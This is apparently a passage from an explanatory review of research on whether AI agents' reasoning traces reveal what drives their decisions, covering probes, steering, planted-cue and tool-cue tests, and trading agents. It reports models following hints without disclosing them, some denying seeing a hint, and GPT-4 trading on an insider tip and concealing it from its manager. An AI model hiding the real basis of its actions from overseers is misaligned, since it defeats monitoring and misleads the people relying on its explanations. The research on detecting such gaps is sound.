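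First, a probe could score highly by detecting cues in the prompt, whether or not the model had decided anything. For example, if a user requests a song and the tool offered is a volume control, anyone reading the prompt can predict that the model will probably not call the tool. In BFCL, the two kinds of request also come from separate collections, so a probe might learn to tell the collections apart. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not compare their probes with a classifier that sees only the text of the prompt.

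Second, they computed the vector from activations before the reasoning but added it throughout the prompt and all of the reasoning, so it could have shifted every sentence the model wrote. At the strongest setting, steering flipped 26 to 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning, but only 18 to 29% without it. If the reasoning only justified a decision that the model had already made, removing it should not have made the model harder to steer. The text probably carried part of the effect, as it did in the thyroid diagnoses.

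### Easy and hard questions

How early a model's answer can be detected depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open models, on multiple-choice questions. At many points in each trace, they tried to identify the final answer with a probe, by making the model answer at once, and by having another language model read the text so far and report whether the trace had reached an answer. They call the reasoning performative if the first two methods can identify the answer well before the other language model can.

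On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe could often identify the final answer from the start, while the reader lagged behind. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, both started with low accuracy and improved more gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improved was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

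One recall question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in one option was over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

Most of the text on the recall questions seems to be unnecessary. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% cut the text by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy. Larger models reached their answers earlier on these questions than smaller ones did. *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's summary of the work, adds that "performative" does not imply deception, since the text only has to be useful to the model.

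DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation in 4.5% of steps in ordinary traces, but in only 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" are therefore some evidence of how uncertain the model is over the whole question. They are poor evidence of when it changes its mind, because their timing did not consistently match shifts in the probe's reading.

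The ICML workshop paper *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a similar pattern in five small models not specially trained to reason. Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes scored at least 0.98 on two tasks, spotting anachronisms and judging whether an action is socially acceptable. The probes scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped the models most.

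Steering often reversed the models' answers and changed their reasoning in different ways. Sometimes the model invented a premise, such as the footballer Lionel Messi playing basketball, and reasoned correctly from it. At other times it kept its premises but drew the opposite conclusion. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest. In such cases the reasoning did not support the new answer. However, Cox and colleagues also steered the model while it wrote the answer, so the steering may have influenced the answer directly.

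The method worked much less well on gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason. Most of the probes were weaker, and steering had barely more effect than a random vector. When Okcu and colleagues steered the same model in their maze, it made the intended move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as with a random vector. However, they applied the vector to only the last 12 or so tokens, so it had much less opportunity to influence the reasoning than in the tool-call experiment.

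### When a leaning becomes a decision

A probe that predicts the action before the reasoning begins may be detecting a first preference, which the model usually keeps but sometimes changes as it reasons. To see how preferences develop, Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and made it choose one of four moves. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. By the final quarter, that had risen to 0.92. The preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning.

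This agent decided after it started reasoning but long before it announced its choice. The researchers could identify a sentence announcing the choice in 753 decisions. In all but about one in a thousand of these, the preference had settled before that sentence, with a median lead of 523 tokens (words and word parts). Anyone reading the trace as it appeared would have thought the agent was undecided for much longer than it was.

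Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found similar settling points on questions in mathematics, logic and science. Gemma 4, a Google model, usually settled 13 to 23% of the way through its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b usually settled 43 to 68% of the way through. The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on difficult mathematics problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the settling point, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the changes came after that point. The study left out questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, so it provides little evidence about easy cases in which a model has an answer from the start.

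A model's answer can change even after a probe predicts it with high confidence. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. It first applied Python 2 rules, and the probe's confidence in the resulting answer reached 90%. At step 38 the reasoning text mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

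Cox and colleagues found that inserted text could also overturn early answers. When they replaced the models' reasoning about anachronisms with dots, the models changed at most 14% of their answers, so they hardly needed the reasoning. When they instead inserted reasoning that implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52 to 78% of their answers. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning later reasoning can overturn them.

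In a smaller study, a model may have reversed its initial preference. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Only driving gets the car washed, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo examined six of the ten runs that ended in "drive", using a second model trained to answer questions about activations. In five of them, the second model still read the activations just before the answer as "walk". Qwen3-8B may have switched to "drive" very late, or the second model may have misread the activations. When Jo tested the second model on activations that included the answer "walk", it identified the answer in 11 of 16 cases if the question offered "walk or drive", but in only 2 of 16 if the question was open.

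An early answer is also not a fault in itself. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) points out that some prompts are so clear that the right decision takes no deliberation. The choice of whether to call a tool is often this simple. But the treasury agent had to choose a stock, an amount and a time, and a probe that detected a leaning towards selling might not show whether the agent would sell 150,000 shares or 400,000.

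### A decision that forms late

*Why2Speak* applies stricter controls to a difficult binary choice, in which Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right in only about 13% of cases, so a probe that always predicted silence could be about 87% accurate without learning anything. The study therefore relies on AUROC and compares each probe with a classifier given only the words of the conversation.

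Before the reasoning, the probe scored 0.664 and the text classifier 0.631, so the activations predicted the decision only slightly better than the text did. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. A second version of the model was trained to decide without reasoning, and its probe scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the text classifier. The method can therefore detect an early decision when there is one, which strengthens the evidence that the reasoning model had not made one.

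The score at the end of the reasoning is harder to interpret because the model has written out its considerations by then, and the probe may be detecting the conclusion from that text. The early result also depends on the conversations used. These tests cut them down to three lines, but on full conversations, the activations did contain some early information about the decision beyond what was in the words.

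A probe can also detect a model's understanding of a situation, which can be mistaken for a decision about it. Before Qwen3-8B began to reason, another probe correctly identified which of five kinds of help the conversation needed, such as a correction or a missing source, about half the time. The model had apparently recognized the problem before it settled whether to speak. Similarly, a probe on the treasury agent might detect that the agent had read the headline as bad news, even if it had not yet decided to sell everything.

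Tests that remove reasoning are also limited, because a result from one trained model may reflect chance in its training. In *Why2Speak*, the advantage of partial reasoning over filler was 12.6 percentage points for the original model. When the researchers retrained the model three times with the same reward, changing only the random seed, the advantage was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points.

### Asking for reasoning can change the decision

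An agent may act differently when an auditor switches on its reasoning to learn why it acts. *Why2Speak* compares the same models with and without reasoning.

| Model | Spoke when it should have stayed silent (without → with reasoning) | Stayed silent when it should have spoken (without → with reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% → 23.2% | 2.6% → 57.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to decide directly | 27.6% → 62.4% | 7.9% → 23.7% |
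| GPT-5.1 | 47.3% → 73.2% | 31.2% → 18.8% |

The original Qwen3-8B spoke almost every time without reasoning, but with reasoning it spoke much less and missed most of the moments when it should have spoken. GPT-5.1, by contrast, spoke more often when it reasoned. The version of Qwen3-8B trained to decide directly made more errors of both kinds when it reasoned. Its reasoning might explain those worse decisions, but it would not explain the decisions the agent makes in normal use.

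Step-by-step reasoning can also change choices about money. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o in a public goods game, in which each of four players can keep money or contribute it to a shared pot. The model cooperated 96% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 33% of the time with 15 steps of reasoning. An auditor who asked for the steps to understand the cooperative agent would be reading the reasoning of a much less cooperative one.

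Reasoning can also change how strongly an agent responds to what it has read. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), Qwen3-32B chose between more and less cautious options, sometimes after reading positive or negative accounts. Positive accounts raised the share of less cautious choices by 31 percentage points without reasoning and by 55 points with it. For negative accounts, the difference between results with and without reasoning was too uncertain to establish that reasoning had an effect.

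Even a request for a brief rationale may change a model's choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) asked models to choose between risky options and explain their choices. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices closer to those of a perfectly rational economic agent, but asking for a full mathematical explanation often moved them away again.

How much reasoning affects decisions depends on the task. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, switching on reasoning left 70 to 97% of safety decisions unchanged. An auditor can measure the effect for a particular agent by running the same cases with reasoning on and off and comparing the actions. If the actions differ, only reasoning produced in the agent's normal mode can explain its normal behavior.

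## What do agents leave out of their reasoning?

The treasury agent never mentioned the headline that made it sell the whole stake. Reading a trace cannot reveal an omission like this, so researchers introduce a cause themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

### The planted-cue test

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and notes its answer, say B. The researcher then repeats the question with a cue that favours another option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue has probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the new reasoning mentions the professor. Under the usual scoring, the trace is unfaithful if the model switched without mentioning the cue.

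Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 and showed that text suggesting a particular answer could sway models whose written explanations didn't mention it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason and also found omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models have denied seeing a hint while using it. Training models to reason may still make their explanations more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the comparison used only one type of cue and one set of questions.

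Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test on three small models not specially trained to reason. They presented the cue as a professor's opinion, as metadata containing an answer, or as black squares marking an option. In every combination of model, cue and question set, the models failed to acknowledge the cue at least 80% of the time when they switched to the suggested answer. For the metadata and the squares, the figure was close to 100%.

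To test their view that such traces may be merely incomplete, they had each model write many traces for the same cued question. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two models. Extra traces made little difference for the metadata and squares cues. An agent that acts once usually writes only one trace, and even the 90% figure is compatible with a low rate of disclosure per trace. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, 16 traces would include at least one mention 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶).

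Zaman and Srivastava also took traces that omitted the cue and replaced them with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. So a trace that omits the cue can still help produce the answer, as in the thyroid diagnoses.

### Cues that arrive through tools

Most planted-cue tests put the cue in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from emails, documents and records that its tools return. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are as open about cues in tool results as about cues in the user's message. Its evaluation, FACE-Eval, contains 5,100 samples.

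Each sample contains a question whose answer could depend on the user's views or background. The cue suggests which of two groups the user belongs to: liberal or conservative, utilitarian or deontological (judging acts by their results or by moral rules), egalitarian or elitist, sceptical or deferential, or expert or novice. It comes from a user profile, emails, Slack messages, personal notes or browsing history. An explicit cue is a summary that states the preference, while an implicit cue is raw material the model has to infer it from. Either kind can appear, with the same wording, in the user's message or in a tool result.

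Each of the five pairs of sides has 20 scenarios. Combining these 100 scenarios with two sides, five sources and five forms of delivery (counting the two formats of the explicit cue in the user's message separately) gives 5,000 samples. Another 100 samples have no cue. Gema and colleagues ran each sample three times on 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models had 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

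In one scenario, a user in Ohio plans to speak at a town hall about a federal grant to resettle 200 Afghan refugees, and asks which arguments to mention. A tool returns some of the user's past messages, including a question about volunteering with a refugee charity and an angry comment about the abandonment of Afghan allies. In its reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B wrote, "We should be balanced," and planned to cover both benefits and concerns. But its answer was a guide to arguing for the grant that ended with an appeal to vote yes. The reasoning listed Cleveland as an example, apparently from one of the retrieved messages, but did not mention the user's views.

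When the retrieved messages suggested that the user was conservative, the model again wrote that it needed to be neutral, then built a case around the costs to the county. It was more open when the tool returned a summary describing the user as progressive, and its reasoning included a plan to "incorporate user's progressive stance".

### Three rates

Gema and colleagues used another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge the reasoning and the answer separately, showing it each without the other. It judged whether the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference; mentioning the preference was not enough. It also judged whether the answer took the user's side. These judgements give three rates.

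| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Cue-following rate (CFR) | The share of cued answers that take the side the cue suggests |
| Verbalized commitment rate (VCR) | Among the answers that follow the cue, the share whose reasoning states the decision to do so |
| Unverbalized adoption rate (UAR) | The share of all cued answers that follow the cue without such a statement |

They are related by a simple formula:

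UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

Suppose 50 of 100 cued answers follow the cue, and the reasoning for 20 of those 50 states the decision to follow it. Then CFR is 50/100 = 0.5 and VCR is 20/50 = 0.4. The other 30 answers follow the cue, but their reasoning doesn't state that decision, so UAR is 30/100 = 0.3, or 0.5 × 0.6.

All 15 models stated the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when a tool returned it. The difference in VCR ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. OLMo seldom followed cues from tools, so its large gap does not mean it often followed them silently. In every model, UAR was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for tool results.

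Tool results look more like stored records than like a user's own words, and models might treat the two differently for that reason alone. Gema and colleagues therefore also put the explicit cue in the user's message, formatted as a stored profile. UAR was still higher for tool results than for this version on 14 of the 15 models.

The models also acknowledged explicit cues more often than implicit ones. Implicit cues are harder to read, but this didn't fully explain the difference. Among the 11 models that rated the clarity of the cues, the estimated VCR was still 0.13 to 0.14 higher for explicit cues when both kinds were equally clear.

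For some models, the type of material made a large difference. These are the VCRs of Qwen 3.5-9B when a tool returned the cue:

| Source | Summary of the preference | Raw material |
|---|---|---|
| User profile | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Browsing history | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Personal notes | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Emails | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Slack messages | 0.11 | 0.15 |

When the same material was in the user's message, the model's VCR was at least 0.83 for every source. Its reasoning therefore recorded most of what the user had told it directly but very little of what it had picked up from the user's emails.

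### Asking for disclosure

Gema and colleagues tried to reduce these omissions by adding an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. It told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. The gap in UAR between tool results and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, including all three Qwen models, it narrowed mainly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without saying so. Only GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models improved on cues from tools.

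A different system prompt told the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning and answers. It changed each model's gap by at most 0.07 and did not close any of them.

Some models disclosed cues more often when they reasoned longer. With more effort, GPT-OSS-120B followed explicit cues in the user's message about as often, as measured by CFR, but its VCR rose from 0.15 at low effort to 0.60 at medium and 0.82 at high. Some of that rise may have occurred because the judge had more text in which to find a statement that counted as disclosure. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling, two of the largest models, showed no consistent improvement with more effort. At every effort setting, all six models with adjustable effort still disclosed cues from tools less often than cues in the user's message.

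The reasoning also gave limited help to GPT-5.6 Luna, a monitor that looked for answers tailored to the user. Given the conversation, the reasoning and the answer, the monitor scored an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73. The reasoning raised its AUROC by 0.010 to 0.019 for cues in the user's message, and made no clear difference for cues from tools. It raised the AUROC of a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, by 0.020 to 0.027 in every condition.

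### What FACE-Eval leaves open

The researchers wrote the tool call in advance, so the models continued from its result without choosing to open an inbox. The cues concern opinions and expertise, and a trading agent may report a price or a headline differently. VCR levels also depend on the judge. GPT-5.6 Luna gave every model a higher VCR on the same traces but reproduced the main patterns, so the direction of the gap is better established than its size.

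It is harder to tell which answers the cue influenced. Every scenario has a cue for each side, so a model that ignored the cues and always took one side would match half of them. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue. But for cues about equality in the user's own words, answers matched the egalitarian cues 35 to 69 percentage points more often than the elitist ones. Some models may have favoured the egalitarian side regardless of the cue, and so had no influence to disclose. If models ignored more of the cues that came from tools, this could also explain part of the gap between user messages and tool results.

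An omission from a reasoning trace does not show that the model meant to hide anything. Gema and colleagues did not ask the models to conceal a cue, and detecting deliberate concealment from a principal requires different tests.

### Correct reasoning without the decisive fact

An omission is especially hard to notice when the remaining reasoning is correct. Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie, in *Correct but Incomplete* (2026), studied such cases by adding the right answer to a question, presented as the user's guess. They tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, science and general knowledge. For each model, they took 30 cases in which it answered wrongly without the guess and correctly with it.

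Richards then read the 180 explanations and found that 173 left out the guess (90 to 100%, depending on the model). About half of those 173 still gave a valid argument for the answer (37 to 59% across models). An auditor who checked every step of one of these valid arguments would find no error and would not learn that the model had seen the answer.

A purchasing agent could produce the same kind of trace. Suppose it has to estimate a fair price for a machine and finds an email in which the seller says they hope to get €40,000. It might then write a sensible calculation of materials, labour and margin that comes to €40,000. Each line could be defensible even if the agent would have reached €34,000 without the email.

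The 180 cases show that such explanations exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use. Only one person classified the cases. The guess also may not have caused every correction, because almost any change to a prompt can alter a small model's answer. On the arithmetic questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 37.8% with the guess, so a few of its corrections could have happened by chance.

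### Factors that nobody planted

In ordinary decisions, an investigator doesn't know in advance which factor is missing from the reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for missing factors in decisions on loans, job candidates and university applicants. A language model reads a few applications and proposes factors that might matter. For each factor, it takes many applications and writes two versions of each that differ only in that factor, and the model under test decides on both. The method reports a factor if it shifts decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain, and if the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

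Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application said they belonged to a religious minority. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where this detail changed its decision. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

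The unmentioned effects in the study were small, from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The models decided on each version of an application only once, so any single reversal could be chance, and only the pattern across many applications shows an influence. Some models mentioned a given factor much more often than others. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Training to reason made little difference in a comparison of two related 32-billion-parameter models, which had the same number of unmentioned factors on the loan task.

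The wording of a question can also influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether an Indian river lies south of an Argentine salt flat and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126 of 200. It rejected the first by comparing hemispheres and the second by arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents, without mentioning a tendency to answer no in either case.

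The share of question pairs with such systematic contradictions ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Another possible explanation, according to the study, is that each wording leads the model to recall different facts.

Few people would think to test some of the factors that affect a model's answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator look for odd responses and edit the prompts to find their causes. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30. Gemma wrote no separate reasoning in this case, but the team also found reasoning models whose behaviour was hard to explain from their visible traces. A model that does well on tests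 with planted cues may therefore still leave out causes that few people would think to test.

### Prices, rankings and web pages

Shopping agents encounter many such influences at once, and their traces are sometimes fairly informative. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents based on 17 models, which chose between two products on a realistic shopping site. The experiments varied prices and ratings and added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" When the products had equal prices and ratings, these lines made Claude Sonnet 4 about 56 percentage points more likely to choose the promoted one. The factors that GPT-4o found in the agents' notes and reasoning roughly matched the measured effects.

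The agents had instructions to record useful information about each product, which may have made their traces more complete than usual. GPT-4o's checklist covered price, rating, promotional lines and "other", so it could not show whether the agents acknowledged the order in which they viewed the products. That order strongly affected some agents' choices. With equal prices and ratings, Gemini 2.5 Flash was about 50 points less likely to choose the product it saw first.

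An agent may also justify a choice by citing a preference the user never stated. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to buy products that were best on two qualities, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop, without ranking the two. When the request named one quality first, the agent bought the inspected product that was best on that quality in 45 of 50 runs. With the order reversed, it favoured the other quality in 41 of 50. The agent explained that the user wanted to prioritise the quality named first.

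A product's position on a website can matter even more. When Li and colleagues moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results, the agent opened its page in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from 0. Across nine simulated marketplaces, tactics such as sponsored placement, delayed fees and urgent messages cut the share of purchases that went to the best product from 78.6% to 17.3%. The study did not measure how often agents mentioned these tactics, but an auditor who checks only the reasons an agent gives could miss large effects like these.

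If an agent's trace mentions an email, price or web page, that is a useful lead to what influenced the decision, but an item's absence from the trace is weak evidence that it had no influence. An auditor can take the items from the execution log and rerun the decision without each one, or with a different price or order of search results. Removing items one at a time can miss an influence if two of them carry the same information. If the treasury agent had read about the downgrade in both a headline and an email, deleting only one might not have changed the decision, so the auditor would also need to rerun it without both.

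## What can traces reveal about trading agents?

A trading agent's execution log shows its orders, but not what the agent expected to happen next. Suppose two agents each pay €20 for a share whose dividends justify a price of only €14. The first has overestimated the dividends. The second knows that the share is overpriced but expects to sell it for €25 next week. Their orders are identical, but a correct dividend forecast would stop only the first agent from buying. A supervisor might be able to tell the two apart by reading their reasoning traces.

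In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) looked for such differences in a simulated stock market where language models did all the trading.

### A share worth 14

They tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. In single-model markets, 20 copies of one model traded with each other. Each mixed market had 12 agents from each of two models. Every agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, practised for three rounds and then traded for 20.

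After each round, a share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability, so the average was 0.7. Cash earned 5% interest. The share's fundamental value is the amount of cash that would earn the same income:

0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14

The experimenters bought back all the shares for 14 at the end, which kept the value constant throughout. They told the agents this value. An agent that paid more than 14 could therefore expect to gain only by reselling at a higher price before the end.

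In each round, an agent received recent prices, its own holdings and two text files it had written earlier. One contained its plans for the coming rounds, and the other contained its insights, such as lessons from past mistakes. The agent replied with an analysis, price forecasts, orders and updated files. A program then set the price at which the most shares could change hands.

On average, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, as it often does when people trade in such experiments. The models differed widely. DeepSeek V3 kept the price almost exactly at 14, whereas with Llama 3.1 70B the price was typically off by more than 10 units.

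Some of the agents' habits were visible without any reasoning text. For example, agents were about 4 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the share had risen above the price they had paid for it. Human investors have the same habit, known as the disposition effect, although the price someone paid for a share has no bearing on what it will earn. The traces were more useful for studying why agents bought overpriced shares.

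### From text to orders

To compare the files with the agents' behaviour, Ouyang and Sui counted the words about buying and selling in each file. A file scored 1 if it had more buying words, −1 if it had more selling words, and 0 if the counts were equal. They then used regressions to estimate how much an agent's forecast, or its chance of buying, rose with each one-point increase in the score.

| File | Forecast for the next round | Same forecast, with controls for round and simulation | Chance of buying in the next round |
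|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 0.404 | 0.103 | 0.205 |
| Insights | 0.855 | 0.449 | 0.167 |

An agent whose plans leaned towards buying was about 20 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer in the next round than one with neutral plans. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the text is "a primary, causal driver" of the agents' trading.

The regressions show only that the text predicts the trades. A rising price could lead an agent to write about buying and also to buy, even if the writing had no effect. The controls in the third column remove the effects of conditions that all agents in a round or a simulation share. With these controls, the link between plans and forecasts shrank by three-quarters and was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The link between plans and buying was almost unchanged, at 0.202. But the controls cannot remove differences that arise between agents during a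 simulation. For example, an agent that has run out of cash cannot buy and has little reason to plan to buy.

According to the paper's main text, agents updated their files before they forecast prices and placed orders, but the reply format in its appendix puts the updates at the end. If the agents followed that format, the updated files could not have influenced the forecasts in the same reply.

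The files could have influenced the orders, because each agent reread its old plans before trading in the next round. A researcher could easily test this by replacing an agent's plans between rounds with those of an agent that had similar holdings but intended to sell, while keeping the prices and instructions the same. If the agent then sold, the new plans would have changed its decision, much as the swapped reasoning did in Mouseli and Moayedi's file experiment.

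### What agents write in a bubble

Ouyang and Sui then had a DeepSeek model read the files and score them on 20 mechanisms that economists have linked to bubbles, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the scores in rounds when the price was above 14 with those in other rounds.

The expectation of reselling the share at a higher price differed most, scoring 0.204 higher in the plans and 0.213 higher in the insights. Following price trends came next, at 0.183 and 0.181. Ouyang and Sui conclude that agents in a bubble often know that the share is overpriced and buy it anyway, betting that they can sell before the price falls. If so, most of these agents resemble the buyer who hopes to sell for €25, and reminding them of the share's value would not be enough to stop them.

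This is the most interesting result in the study, but the scoring makes it less certain. The DeepSeek model saw the current price, the fundamental value and recent returns next to each agent's text, so it may have inferred speculation partly from the prices. Hiding this market data would have made the test fairer. The definition of the resale mechanism requires only that an agent expects to sell at a higher price, which it can do without thinking the share is overpriced. Any price above 14 counted as a bubble, so the comparison includes rounds in which the share was only slightly overpriced.

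What agents have been told may also affect whether they write about overpricing. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 15 models. Six agents at a time forecast the price of an asset, and their forecasts determined that price. The agents knew the dividend (3) and the interest rate (5%) but had to work out the fundamental value (60) themselves. They wrote a justification before each forecast. In markets with bubbles, these justifications seldom mentioned the fundamental value.

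### Changing the instructions

To test whether the mechanisms cause bubbles, Ouyang and Sui added an instruction to every agent's prompt that either encouraged or discouraged one of them. Without any added instruction, the average price was 16.96. These are the results for five of the 20 mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Rise in plan scores during bubbles | Price when encouraged | Price when discouraged |
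|---|---|---|---|
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 0.204 | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Following price trends | 0.183 | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Recognising that traders disagree about value | 0.078 | 16.78 | 16.25 |
| Waiting because it is unclear when others will sell | 0.040 | 16.79 | 16.94 |
| Believing that "this time is different" | 0.000 | 22.53 | 14.91 |

(The paper describes these figures as changes in the mechanisms' scores, but the scores cannot exceed 1, so the figures are almost certainly prices.)

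Telling agents to follow trends nearly tripled the bubble's overpricing, from about 3 units to more than 8, and telling them not to follow trends halved it. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions in the prompts of commercial trading agents.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about the reasoning text. An agent told to chase rising prices still has that instruction when it writes its orders, and it may follow the instruction directly, whatever its plans contain. The table also shows that the text is an unreliable guide to which instructions will affect the price. Agents wrote about belief in a new era no more often during bubbles than at other times, yet encouraging that belief produced the highest price. They wrote more about disagreement during bubbles, but encouraging them to consider it hardly moved the price.

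Saxena and colleagues found more direct evidence that reasoning can contribute to a bubble. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles when it reasoned before forecasting but not when they switched its reasoning off. This result does not show which part of the reasoning mattered. It may also not hold for other models, since reasoning can change an agent's decisions in either direction, as it did in *Why2Speak*.

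### The words before a trade

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) present similar evidence in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* but draw more cautious conclusions. They had 11 buyers and 11 sellers trade an unnamed good for five rounds. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. If the market worked perfectly, six units would sell for $2.00 each in every round.

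The agents mostly improved on the best offer by one cent, and only occasionally accepted an offer from the other side. Agents based on GPT-5.4 usually waited until the gap between the best bid and the best asking price had almost closed. As a result, they made only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round, and their markets achieved 36 to 67% of the possible gains.

Struski and colleagues could read the reasoning of only one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared the words it used before making a small price change with those it used before accepting an offer. Words such as "strategic" and "maximize" were typical before small changes, while "waiting", "secure" and "guarantee" were typical before acceptances. They suggest that the agents gave more weight to profit at first and more to completing a trade later. But they call the traces only suggestive, because the words do not show what made an agent switch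 and the reasoning may not reflect the computation behind the decision.

Their caution is justified because an agent about to accept an offer needs words for accepting one, so some of this change in vocabulary would appear whatever the motive. Similarly, a plan written just before a purchase would contain buying words whatever the motive. Researchers could learn more about motives by shortening the round and checking whether agents accept worse offers when less time is left.

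### Evidence cited and evidence used

Traders' explanations usually cite evidence, and a reader can count how often they mention each kind. Yu, Li and You (2025) did this in *LiveTradeBench* for agents based on 21 models. The agents managed portfolios for 50 trading days using live prices and news, dividing their funds among 15 American stocks and cash, or among bets on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events. Another language model recorded whether each day's reasoning mentioned the news, past prices or the agent's current holdings.

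Of the three kinds of information, agents in both markets mentioned news most often, followed by past prices. Agents on Polymarket mentioned news more often than those trading stocks, which put more emphasis on price trends. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on all three.

The counts measure what the agents cited, which may differ from what they used. Agents mentioned their current holdings least, for example, but may still have kept them largely out of habit. A second test in the study replaced each day's portfolio with one from several days earlier. This lowered returns on Polymarket by around 2%, while a two-day delay made almost no difference for stocks. The Polymarket agents were evidently responding to something recent, but it could have been prices, news or both.

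On 13 October 2025, most agents switched from betting against a ceasefire in Ukraine that year to betting on one. The market price hardly moved, so they made no profit. Yu and colleagues attribute the switch to two headlines, one of which quoted President Zelenskyy as saying that the Gaza deal brought hope for Ukraine. An investigator could test this explanation by rerunning that day without the headlines.

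Counting citations is even less informative when an agent hides its reason. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 received an insider tip while under pressure to perform. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually concealed this from its manager. Counting the evidence in its messages to the manager would have missed the tip, the most important piece of evidence. The survey also reports on Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. In one test, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

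### Better arguments, similar returns

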